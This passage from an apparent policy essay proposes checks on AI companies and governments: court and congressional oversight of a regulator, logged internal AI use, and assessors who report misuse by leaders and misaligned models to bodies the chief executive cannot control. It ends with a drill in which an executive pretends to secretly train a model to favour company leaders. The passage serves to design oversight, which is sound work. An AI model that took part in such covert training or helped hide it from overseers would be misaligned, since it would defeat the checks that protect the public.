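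The essay says no democracy should allow the use of AI for mass surveillance of citizens or mass propaganda. It also calls for limits on the ties between AI companies and the government, and suggests oversight by branches of government other than the executive. Congress could apply such oversight to the new regulator, for example by requiring it to give reasons to a court before it blocked a model. A president would then find it harder to use the regulator to demand favours, and the company would also have to explain itself to someone outside the president's control.

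### How to divide the work

Companies and governments could each do what the other can't. Developers would keep records of internal use of their AI systems and require a second person's approval for anything unusual, and governments would require both by law.

Assessors would check for misuse by leaders as well as for misaligned models. They would give their full findings to the regulator, a committee of Congress, and a board committee that the chief executive can't dismiss, so that no single official or executive could suppress a warning. The committees would need strict security because the findings could help foreign spies or competitors.

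Giving the findings to more people increases the chance of a leak, so companies will probably resist sharing them. One compromise would be to send Congress only the findings about leaders' conduct, without technical details. This would protect most trade secrets, and legislators could still understand, for example, a finding that an executive had secretly run 50,000 copies of a model.

A company could test these arrangements the way it tests its defences against hackers. The board could ask a trusted executive to pretend to start a forbidden project, such as secretly training a small model to favour the company's leaders. A few directors would know about the exercise, but the security staff and the assessors would not. The board would then measure how long it took anyone to notice, and check whether the warning reached the committee without passing through the chief executive's office.
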